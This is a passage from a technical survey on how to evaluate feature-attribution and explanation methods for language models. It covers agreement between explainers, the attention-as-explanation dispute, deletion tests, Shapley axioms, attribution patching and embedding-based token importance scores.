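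Agreement probably improved partly because the models became simpler. If a model's gradient is the same everywhere between the baseline and the input, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients can differ less. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed that their models became more nearly linear. But linearity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because models trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights, also became more linear with almost no gain in agreement.

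Jukić and colleagues increased agreement between explanations of text classifiers without adding an agreement term to the loss. One of their techniques, tying, penalises the model when its internal vector for a token moves far from the token's original embedding. On film-review sentences, tying raised the average Kendall's tau between explainers on DistilBERT from 0.15 to 0.33, while the F1 score changed only from 0.83 to 0.82. Tying was already known to make attention a more faithful explanation, so Jukić and colleagues suspect that disagreement and unfaithfulness have a common cause. Another possibility is that tying limits how much words influence one another inside the model, which would make methods that treat interactions differently agree more.

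In both studies, the explanations describe the retrained model. They may be useful to someone who plans to use that model, but they don't resolve a disagreement about the original one. When the loss directly rewards agreement, training can account for high agreement even if the explanations aren't faithful.

### What averaging can and cannot gain

When explainers disagree, one response is to average them. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a fairness measure for explanations, uses a weighted average of methods such as SHAP and LIME as a "stabilizing mechanism". Averaging stabilises scores when the methods' errors are largely independent, as with sampling noise, but it can't remove an error that all the methods share.

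Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, make the benefit precise. Assuming that a true explanation exists, they show that

$$\text{average error of the methods} = \text{error of their mean} + \text{spread around the mean}$$

where all three terms use squared differences. Suppose a word's true score is 5 and two explainers give it 3 and 9. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean of 6 has a squared error of only 1, and the spread is 9. If both explainers had given the word 9, the squared error would be 16 before and after averaging. Averaging therefore gains nothing when explainers agree, even if they are both badly wrong.

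The mean can also be less accurate than the best single method. If the explainers had given the word scores of 5 and 9, the first would be exactly right and the mean of 7 would be off by 2.

In experiments on image classifiers, the mean of several explanations sometimes does at least as well as the best individual method and sometimes does worse. Rieger and Hansen removed the most important image regions according to each explanation and measured how quickly the output fell. On five networks, the mean did at least as well as every individual method. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) compared the scores of altered pixels with the resulting change in the output. The plain mean did worse than the best individual method on all five networks they tested.

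Decker and colleagues got better results by choosing the weights separately for each image. They altered each image 50 times, found the weights that best predicted the changes in the model's output, and tested the result on 200 new alterations. For DeiT, an image transformer, the prediction error was 0.335 for the weighted average, compared with 0.385 for the best individual method and 0.449 for the plain mean. The improvement came from testing the explanations against the model, not from the explainers' agreement. Decker and colleagues warn that the combination could still inherit a weakness shared by all the methods.

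Other ways of combining explainers make different mistakes more likely. Rieger and Hansen also tried dividing each average score by the standard deviation between methods, which lowers the score of features that the methods disagree about. This helps if disagreement indicates error, but it also favours errors that the methods share. *TracLLM* keeps each passage's highest score from any method, so one method can identify a passage that the others miss, but a passage that one method wrongly scores highly also keeps its high score.

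Averaging two methods' scores can also produce numbers that can't be interpreted as either method's scores. For the review with "superb", "wonderful" and "funny", averaging leave-one-out with Shapley values gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). These numbers are neither the effects of deleting each word, which leave-one-out measures, nor shares of the total score, which Shapley values measure.

### Low agreement doesn't show unfaithfulness

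Two explainers can disagree and both be faithful, because "importance" can mean different things. As the three-word review shows, ranking words by the effect of deleting them and ranking them by their share of the total score can produce opposite orders, both correct. Jukić and colleagues argue that a single trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so if two explainers disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. This would be right if "importance" had only one meaning.

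Their own results fit this objection. They expected explainers to agree most on texts that the model learned easily, but found the opposite. On film-review sentences, the average Pearson correlation was 0.24 for easy texts and 0.36 for ambiguous ones, and the other three datasets showed the same pattern. They suggest that an easy text contains a lot of evidence for the same prediction, so small changes hardly affect the output. This redundancy makes leave-one-out differ from Shapley values.

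Even accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). In the three-word review, leave-one-out would do better on a test that deletes one word at a time, while Shapley values would do better on a test that requires the scores to add up to the total change. The paper concludes that choosing a test is not a neutral measurement decision.

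When two explainers estimate the same quantity, such as Shapley values for the same output and value function, low agreement means that at least one of them is inaccurate. Running both with more samples could help show which one.

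## What goes wrong when one method serves as ground truth for another?

An explainer that copies a reference method, including its errors, scores higher against that method than an explainer that describes the model perfectly. Comparing the two therefore makes sense only if the explainer is supposed to approximate the quantity that the reference computes. Even then, someone has to decide whether that quantity is worth knowing. The best-known example is the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

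### The attention dispute

Jain and Wallace tested models with three parts. An encoder turns each word into a vector called a hidden state, an attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, in which each hidden state can depend on the whole text. For contrast, they trained a simpler "averaging" model in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

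For every test example, they compared the attention weights with two references. One was leave-one-out, the change in the predicted probabilities when a word is removed. The other was the size of the output's derivative with respect to each word, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The table shows the mean Kendall's tau on six of their datasets, with a range where the classes gave different results.

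| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 (questions about short stories) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
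| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Jain and Wallace expected the averaging model's higher taus, and the formula for the gradient shows why. Let $\alpha_s$ be the attention weight on hidden state $h_s$. A two-class model outputs $y = \sigma(z)$ with $z = \theta \cdot \sum_s \alpha_s h_s$, where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns $z$ into a probability. With fixed attention weights, the derivative for the word at position $t$ is

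$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(z)\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging model, that word affects only its own hidden state, so only the term with $s = t$ remains:

$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\right| = \alpha_t\,\left|\sigma'(z)\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

The attention weight is a factor in the gradient score, so some of the correlation between them is built in. This weakens Jain and Wallace's argument that if noise among unimportant words explained the BiLSTM's low taus, it should have lowered the averaging model's taus too. The shared factor can make both methods rank even the unimportant words similarly.

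In a BiLSTM, every hidden state can depend on the word at position $t$, so that word's gradient score mixes all the attention weights. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is why attention weights agree poorly with gradient scores. A heatmap displays each attention weight on a single word, but the weight belongs to a hidden state that may carry information about many words.

Keeping the attention weights fixed also leaves out any effect a word has by redirecting the model's attention. Leave-one-out includes that effect and gave similar taus, so fixing the weights doesn't explain the low correlations.

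Jain and Wallace say that neither reference is necessarily ground truth, but argue that poor correlation with both should make practitioners cautious. That warning is fair, although both references measure how the output responds to changes in a word, so together they provide less evidence than two independent measures would.

Their other argument doesn't need a reference method. They searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while barely changing its output. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01. They argue that if both sets of weights lead to the same output, a heatmap that highlights "waste" is misleading.

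The reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputes this second argument but accepts the correlation results as convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, so replacing them by hand for each example produces weights the model would never compute. They also argue that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by training new models to match the original model's predictions with different attention. On the IMDb film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a trained model can perform about as well with different attention, although the difference is less extreme than what Jain and Wallace found by changing the weights for one example at a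 time.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this model's F1 score was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an altered model. They concluded that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about how words relate to labels. But a word can help the simpler model even if the original model didn't rely on it.

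Their point that several explanations can be valid also undermines the correlation test, which they did not challenge. Attention could be one valid explanation and still correlate weakly with gradients.

### Higher correlation as evidence of improvement

*Order in the Court* (2021), the workshop version of Neely and colleagues' paper, describes how Jain and Wallace's test spread to other studies. Researchers began to use a higher correlation as evidence that a new method or model was better.

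Abnar and Zuidema did this for attention rollout and attention flow. Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token. The table gives average Spearman correlations for the final layer. The first two columns are for their small verb-number model, and "blank-out" is their variant of leave-one-out.

| Method | Blank-out | Gradients | Gradients, DistilBERT |
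|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The size of rollout's improvement over raw attention depends on the reference. Rollout's correlation is 0.42 higher than raw attention's when blank-out is the reference, but only 0.08 higher when gradients are. On DistilBERT the gain is 0.04, measured on 100 sentences whose correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and all three methods correlate very weakly with gradients.

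The choice of layer matters too. Judged by correlation with blank-out, raw attention in the first layer (0.69) did almost as well as rollout in the last (0.71).

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found that the hidden states of an ordinary LSTM point in similar directions, so their weighted average hardly changes when the attention weights do. They added a penalty for this similarity to the training loss, and the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose by an average of 65%.

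That figure is the average of the relative changes, and more than half of it comes from two datasets whose correlations started below 0.20. The mean correlation rose 40%, from 0.54 to 0.76. On SNLI, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

The new training changes both the attention and the gradients, so a higher correlation between them doesn't show which one improved. If hidden states become more specific to their own words, the term with $s = t$ dominates the gradient formula and the gradient score moves closer to the attention weight. This may be a real improvement, because the weight on a hidden state is then more informative about the word at that position. Other tests in the paper are better evidence of this than the correlation. For example, shuffling the attention weights changed the new models' outputs significantly, but on several datasets it barely changed the ordinary LSTM's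 outputs.

The choice of coefficient also matters. Mohankumar and colleagues avoided Kendall's tau because the many low-ranked words add noise to it. Even before their changes, attention had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with gradients on SST, while Jain and Wallace found a tau of about 0.40. The two studies' models differ somewhat, but part of the gap probably comes from using different coefficients.

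Using agreement as the standard can also make a change to a model's attention look like a step backward. *Order in the Court* cites a 2021 study by Meister and colleagues in which forcing attention onto fewer words lowered attention's agreement with other explanation methods. Some of that drop might come from ties, since sparse attention gives many words a weight of exactly zero.

### Three objections

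Neely and colleagues give three reasons to stop using agreement to evaluate explanation methods. One is that methods applied to a transformer mostly don't agree with each other, so it is unclear why attention should have to agree with them. This shows that the choice of reference matters a great deal, but not that every reference is wrong. If leave-one-out were the right standard, its disagreement with LIME would only show that LIME is inaccurate.

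Heatmaps can look alike even when their rankings barely correlate. Top-k overlap partly avoids this problem, but Neely and colleagues argue that $k$ is hard to choose systematically across models, tasks and datasets.

Their third objection, that there may be no single ideal ranking of the tokens, is more fundamental. They ask which of two words matters more if the two together indicate a contradiction. There may be no correct answer, and an explainer that orders the words differently from the reference would then lose points without having made a mistake.

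They suggest instead trying several explainers, having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, and running other diagnostic tests. The human check measures plausibility, so it can't replace agreement as a test of faithfulness.

### What a score against an imperfect reference can show

Even if every token has one true importance score, high agreement with an imperfect reference is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose a reference has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, and a candidate explainer has a correlation of 0.8 with the reference. The candidate's correlation with the truth can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

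To see why, scale the true scores $t$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write the reference as

$$r = 0.6\,t + 0.8\,e$$

where $e$ is the reference's error, scaled the same way and uncorrelated with $t$. Since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, the reference also has variance 1, and its correlation with the truth is 0.6. Two very different candidates get the same score against it:

- The candidate $c = e$ consists of nothing but the reference's error. Its correlation with the reference is 0.8, and its correlation with the truth is 0.
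- The candidate $c = 0.96\,t + 0.28\,e$ is nearly perfect. Its correlation with the reference is $0.96 \times 0.6 + 0.28 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, and its correlation with the truth is 0.96.

For the general case, let $a$ be the candidate's correlation with the reference and $b$ the reference's correlation with the truth. Split the candidate and the truth into a part that follows the reference and a remainder:

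$$c = a\,r + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u, \qquad t = b\,r + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,w$$

The remainders $u$ and $w$ have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with $r$, so the correlation between $c$ and $t$ is $ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$ times the correlation between $u$ and $w$. That last correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, which gives the limits

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For a reference with $b = 0.6$, the limits are as follows:

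| Score against the reference | Lowest correlation with the truth | Highest correlation with the truth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | −0.58 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A perfect explainer scores 0.6 against this reference, so any higher score proves that the candidate is imperfect. As the score rises from 0.6 to 1.0, the score of an exact copy of the reference, the candidate's best possible accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.60. But its worst possible accuracy rises, so a very high score against a fairly accurate reference does rule out a useless explainer.

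A method's agreement with a reference method guarantees that it correlates positively with the truth only if $a^2 + b^2 > 1$, where $a$ is the method's correlation with the reference and $b$ is the reference's correlation with the truth. For a text where rollout has a correlation of 0.71 with blank-out, blank-out's correlation with the truth would have to exceed about 0.70, and nobody knows whether it does.

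Comparing candidates would be fair if none shared errors with the reference. Each candidate's score would then be $b$ times its correlation with the truth, so the most accurate candidate would score highest. No score could exceed $b$, so a score of 0.8 against a reference with $b = 0.6$ means that the candidate shares some of the reference's errors.

These limits apply to Pearson correlation and to Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. They also apply when the reference scores come from sentence-embedding similarity instead of an explainer.

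### Deletion tests favour related explainers

A test can contain a reference method without naming one. Many studies alter the words that an explainer ranks highest and measure how much the probability of the predicted class falls. The average fall is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i)\big]$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the altered version of text $x_i$ and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. If the test deletes a single word, the fall is that word's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out ranks highest the word whose deletion lowers the probability most, so no other explainer can beat it on this test.

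Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, call this "logic trap 2": the test uses one attribution method as the ground truth for another. They showed its effect on a BERT model for SST-2 by comparing three explainers:

- Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time.
- Marg averages over replacement words that BERT considers likely.
- HEDGE scores a stretch of text by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding.

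Any of the three can come out best, depending on how the test alters the text. "Fall" is the average drop in probability, and "area" is the area under the probability curve as the test alters more words.

| How the test alters the text | Measure | Better | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletes important words | Fall | Higher | **0.541** | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Deletes important words | Area | Lower | **0.526** | 0.638 | 0.588 |
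| Replaces important words with BERT's suggestions | Fall | Higher | 0.378 | 0.324 | **0.391** |
| Replaces important words with BERT's suggestions | Area | Lower | 0.666 | 0.702 | **0.617** |
| Pads unimportant words | Area | Higher | 0.896 | **0.984** | 0.874 |

In each case, the explainer that alters text the same way the test does scores highest. HEDGE came last in the first four rows and first in the fifth, although the model and explanations stayed the same.

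The deletion test is exactly equivalent to leave-one-out only when it deletes one word. The number of deleted words can also change which method does better. In the three-word review, where "superb" and "wonderful" are substitutes, leave-one-out does better than Shapley values when the test deletes one word. When it deletes two, Shapley values do better, because their choice lowers the score by 1.0 and leave-one-out's choice lowers it by only 0.3.

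The same problem affects the removal test in which CERTA and LEMON did better than the importance scores that models generate for their own predictions. Both methods alter the input, as the test does, so the result is weaker evidence that they are more faithful in general.

The one-word deletion test measures how far the probability falls when a word is deleted, which is a real fact about the model. Someone who wants to know which word to delete should therefore prefer the explainer that scores best on it. Ju and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare explainers at all. But it is a mistake to call the best-scoring explainer the most faithful without adding "for deletions".

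### Do axioms single out one correct method?

The best defence of a reference method is a proof that no other method has the properties a fair attribution should have. Shapley values have such a proof. For a given value function, they are the only scores that meet four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total change in value.
- Two words that always contribute equally get the same score.
- A word that never changes the value gets zero.
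- If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

The proof breaks the value function into simple pieces. Each piece adds a fixed amount when all the words in some group are present and nothing otherwise. Words outside the group must get zero, and the words inside must share the amount equally. Adding up a word's shares across all the pieces gives its final score, so only one set of scores is possible. In the three-word review, "superb" adds 1, "wonderful" adds 1, and having both subtracts 1. "Superb" therefore gets 1 minus half of 1, or 0.5.

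Lundberg and Lee used a uniqueness result to argue for SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued from axioms that the straight path in Integrated Gradients is the canonical choice. If either argument succeeded, an explainer that disagreed with the canonical method would be wrong.

One problem is that the two canonical methods, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, can give different scores. Suppose a model computes $x_1x_2^2$, where each input goes from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the text. Shapley values depend only on the outputs with each input present or absent. The output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so each input gets ½. Integrated Gradients also depends on the values in between. Along the straight path, the first input gets $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$ and the second gets $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$. Both sets of scores add up to 1,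 and both methods give interchangeable inputs equal scores, but these two inputs are interchangeable only if the values between 0 and 1 are ignored.

The axioms also don't determine the value function. In the "San Francisco" example, "Francisco" gets 0 with one value function and 0.25 with another, and each is the unique Shapley value for its value function.

The uniqueness of Shapley values also doesn't show that they are the right scores for the user's question. The axioms describe a fair way to divide a total, which isn't what an editor who wants to cut one word needs to know. Completeness and linearity, two of the properties that single out Shapley values, cause the problem for questions about small changes to the input in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

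Finally, software often only estimates the canonical quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, yet they barely correlated on DistilBERT, so the proof gives no reason to trust either as a reference.

### Approximating a defined quantity

A comparison with a reference is fair when researchers define the reference first and use the explainer only to compute it faster. The same reasoning applies to activation patching, which measures the importance of a model's internal components, such as single neurons, instead of input tokens.

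Activation patching needs two prompts. One might be "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should complete with "Spain", and the other might replace "Barcelona" with "Beijing". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second. The component's effect is the resulting change in a chosen score, such as the log-probability of "Spain". Each component needs a separate run, and a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

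Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Here $n(x)$ and $n(x')$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the score. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways this estimate can miss important components.

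A linear estimate of a patching effect can be inaccurate when the gradient is near zero. Suppose an attention weight equals $\sigma(z)$, and patching moves $z$ from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at 6 is so small that the linear estimate is a fall of only 0.02. The estimate can also be inaccurate when effects cancel. If a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

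The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. To reduce cancellation, it also repeats the estimate with the gradient blocked through a different layer each time, then averages the absolute values. This second change moved up three important neurons that AtP had ranked far too low. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so the cancellation there must have had another source.

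Kramár and colleagues scored each method by how many runs of the model it needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects, rather than by correlation. This suits the task because exact patching quickly exposes a component that a method ranks too high but might never reach one that it ranks too low. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, AtP needed far fewer runs than the alternatives, and AtP\* missed fewer important components. But AtP\*'s repeated gradient calculations take extra time, so it can do worse than AtP when AtP has missed little.

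Correlation with the exact effects captures only part of an approximation's error. If the estimates and the exact effects have means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, and correlation $r$, the mean squared error is

$$(\bar a - \bar b)^2 + (s_a - s_b)^2 + 2s_as_b(1-r)$$

The correlation affects only the last term. Estimates that are all twice the true effects, or all too high by the same amount, still correlate perfectly with them.

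Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of attribution patching on a single prompt tend to share one sign. Their method measures 256 components per layer exactly, takes the median error in a representative sample of them, and adds it to all the unchecked estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the mean absolute error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. The remaining error was about 1% of the total effect. Because the correction shifts every unchecked estimate by the same amount, it doesn't change the correlation between those estimates and their exact values, so reporting only that correlation would have hidden the improvement.

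The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were also unreliable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-recall task, but increased it by 52% for one model on another task.

The same approach works for input tokens. An ablation removes part of the input and records the change in the output. AT2, one of the methods in the hidden-password test, uses each head's attention weights as features and learns from ablations how much each head should count. Comparing its predictions with the results of new ablations therefore directly tests whether it does what it was trained to do. The password test, where AT2 had a low hit ratio, did not measure this.

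"Ablation effects" still needs a precise definition. For the three-word review, one can remove every possible set of words and correlate the model's output with the sum of the scores of the words that remain. Or one can remove single words only and correlate each drop in output with that word's score:

| Attribution | All sets of words | Single words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.84 | −1.00 |
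| Leave-one-out (0, 0, 0.3) | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Shapley values do better on one target, and leave-one-out does better on the other. The highest correlation any additive explanation could reach on the first target is 0.84, because the effects of the words "superb" and "wonderful" don't simply add up.

A close approximation to activation patching doesn't show that patching itself is a good measure of importance. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching often gives significantly different results from another way of measuring a component's contribution. Its results also depend on the choice of second prompt, the score, and the direction of patching between the two prompts.

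Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate effect estimates for individual components don't show that a group of those components faithfully explains the model's behaviour. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an output, exact patching of each one alone gives an effect of zero, and so would a perfect approximation. Disabling both neurons would still change the output.

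## Can sentence-embedding similarity check an explanation?

A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate model, called an encoder, assigns to a text so that similar texts get nearby vectors. Comparing embeddings can help show whether a change to a prompt changed a model's answer. But it can't show by itself that an explanation is faithful, because the result depends on which texts the encoder places close together, and many encoders give a sentence and its negation almost the same vector.

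Researchers use embeddings to score the parts of an input in three ways:

- **Prompt re-embedding** deletes a token from the prompt and measures how far the prompt's own embedding moves.
- **Answer comparison** deletes tokens from the prompt, runs the model again and measures how far the embedding of its answer moves.
- **Passage matching** compares the embedding of the answer with the embedding of each passage the model was given.

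Only answer comparison observes how the explained model responds to a changed input.

### Re-embedding the prompt

Watchful, a company whose intellectual property Thoughtworks later acquired, released a prompt re-embedding method in 2023. Thoughtworks' *A surprisingly effective way to estimate token importance in LLM prompts* describes the steps. The method embeds the whole prompt, removes one word, embeds what is left and compares the two vectors. It then restores the word and moves on to the next. With cosine similarity as the comparison, the score of word $i$ is

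$$1 - \cos\big(E(x),\,E(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $x$ is the prompt and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without word $i$.

This formula includes neither the explained model nor its output, so a given prompt gets the same scores whichever model is being explained. In BigDATAwire's *Watchful Plots Transparency of Black Box LLMs* (2023), the company promoted the method as one that works with GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude or any other model, and it does run for any of them. The method also can't score a word differently for different aspects of the output. In the prompt "Name the capital of Peru in French", the word "French" should matter a lot to the language of the answer and very little to which city the model names, but prompt re-embedding gives it one score for both.

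Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, use a simpler embedding. They take a fixed vector of 50 numbers for each word from GloVe, a table of word vectors learned from large amounts of text, and add the vectors up. If $e_k$ is the vector of word $k$ and $E$ is the sum, deleting the word leaves $E - e_k$. They compute an angular score and a magnitude score:

$$A_k = \frac{1-\cos(E,\,E-e_k)}{2}, \qquad M_k = \frac{\big|\,\|E\|-\|E-e_k\|\,\big|}{\|E\|}$$

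A "dimensional" score $D_k$ adds up the sizes of the numbers in the word's vector, giving more weight to those whose sign is opposite to that of the sum. The word's importance is the product $A_k M_k D_k$.

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so each word gets the same score in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog". Ahmed and colleagues also describe a statistical model that accounts for a word's position, but they train it to reproduce the original formula's rankings, so it has no independent information for correcting those rankings.

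They acknowledge that "not" may have low angular and magnitude scores, but say the dimensional score ensures that it still gets enough weight. This is unlikely because the three scores are multiplied. In their example prompt, "The" has an angular score of 0.05 and a magnitude score of 0.03. If "not" had those two scores and the highest dimensional score in the example, 15.67, its importance would be 0.02, while the lowest importance of any content word in the prompt is 1.06.

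The example scores also can't have come from the formulas. The vectors $E - e_k$ for all $n$ words add up to $(n-1)E$, so

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\|E-e_k\|}{\|E\|}\cos(E,\,E-e_k) = n-1$$

The example has seven words, so the sum should be 6. The angular and magnitude scores given for those words allow a sum of at most about 0.3.

### Watchful's test

Watchful checked its method against Integrated Gradients on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It used five prompts, from mechanical to more open-ended tasks, and two sets of embeddings: GPT-2's own and those of ada-002, an OpenAI encoder. It treated Integrated Gradients as the "ground truth" and measured agreement with Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Thoughtworks reports strong alignment on most prompts, but not on the fifth.

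This test compares two proxies without checking either against GPT-2's behaviour. One such check would have been to delete the highest-scored words and record how GPT-2's output changed. Integrated Gradients is also a doubtful standard for a transformer, since it barely correlated with DeepLIFT on DistilBERT. If it is inaccurate, even high agreement with it would do little to show that an explanation is correct.

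The ada-002 embeddings matched GPT-2's attributions better than GPT-2's own embeddings did. Watchful took this as a sign that embedding quality matters more than a similar architecture. But both methods may give higher scores to content words than to function words in almost any text, in which case some of the agreement would have nothing to do with how GPT-2 processed the prompt. Comparing the embedding scores with attributions shuffled among the content words would have tested this.

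The choice of agreement scores makes the result harder to interpret. Watchful avoided Kendall's tau, claiming that it is sensitive to the magnitude of the scores, but tau depends only on their order. Watchful did use Pearson correlation, which a single shared outlier can inflate. Cosine similarity may also be high by chance, because the embedding shifts in the formula above can't be negative and the attributions may be mostly positive too.

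Watchful called the work a proof of concept and acknowledged that GPT-2 might have been a poor source of ground truth. It expected better alignment with a more capable model. But a prompt's embedding scores don't depend on the model being tested, so alignment would improve only if the more capable model's attributions happened to be closer to those scores.

### Can one model's attributions stand in for another's?

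Attributions measured on GPT-2 would be more useful if other models relied on the same words. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how closely attributions agree across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main task was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. They recorded each model's log-odds (the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other), then removed one sentence or word at a time and recorded the change. The table gives the median $r^2$, the squared Pearson correlation, across pairs of models.

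| What the two models are compared on | Sentences removed | Words removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predictions (log-odds) | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Leave-one-out attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |

The attribution figures correspond to correlations of about 0.67 for sentences and 0.41 for words. Noise doesn't explain the low agreement on sentences, because repeated measurements gave a ceiling of at least 0.913 for $r^2$. Shuffling the attributions gave a floor of 0.175.

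The gap between predictions and attributions comes partly from pooling the "yes" and "no" questions. Two models that get most questions right will both separate the two groups, which raises the correlation between their log-odds. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median $r^2$ was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among the "no" questions, it was 0.407 and 0.429. So whether models agree more on answers than on reasons depends on the grouping, but their agreement on attributions is moderate either way.

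These results also limit what prompt re-embedding can achieve. It returns one attribution per prompt, and the best single attribution for all eleven models would be the average of their standardised attributions. If every pair of models correlated at 0.41, that average would correlate with each model at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+10\times 0.41}{11}} \approx 0.68$$

Even the best possible method that ignored the model could do no better on average, and nothing suggests that a sentence encoder comes close to it.

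Average attention weights were strongly correlated between open models (median $r^2$ of 0.904), but they barely predicted leave-one-out attributions (median $r^2$ of 0.002). Two models can therefore have very similar attention patterns that indicate almost nothing about which sentences affect their answers.

A substitute model works better on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which passage sentence most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words was right 63% of the time. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

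### Comparing the answers

Answer comparison runs the explained model many times. It starts with the answer to the full prompt, then removes different sets of tokens, collects a new answer each time and measures its similarity to the original. If $r(S)$ is the model's answer when only the tokens in $S$ remain, and $N$ is the full set, the value function is

$$v(S) = \cos\big(E(r(S)),\,E(r(N))\big)$$

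An explainer can then compute leave-one-out scores or Shapley values from $v$. A token gets a high score if removing it tends to make the answer less similar to the original.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, popularised this approach, although the paper's formula doesn't use sentence embeddings. It represents each answer by TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, so a paraphrase with no words in common would have a similarity of zero. The method always includes the prompts with exactly one token missing, adds a random sample of other combinations, and scores each token by

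$$\phi_i = \text{average similarity with token } i \;-\; \text{average similarity without it}$$

Despite the name, this isn't the Shapley formula, which weights subsets by size. If the sample contained every subset, the difference would count them all equally and give a related quantity called the Banzhaf value. If the sample contains only the prompts with one token missing, the ranking matches leave-one-out's.

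Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words got lower scores than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for scores that a language model stated when prompted, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 is noise, and it is about half the size of TokenSHAP's difference.

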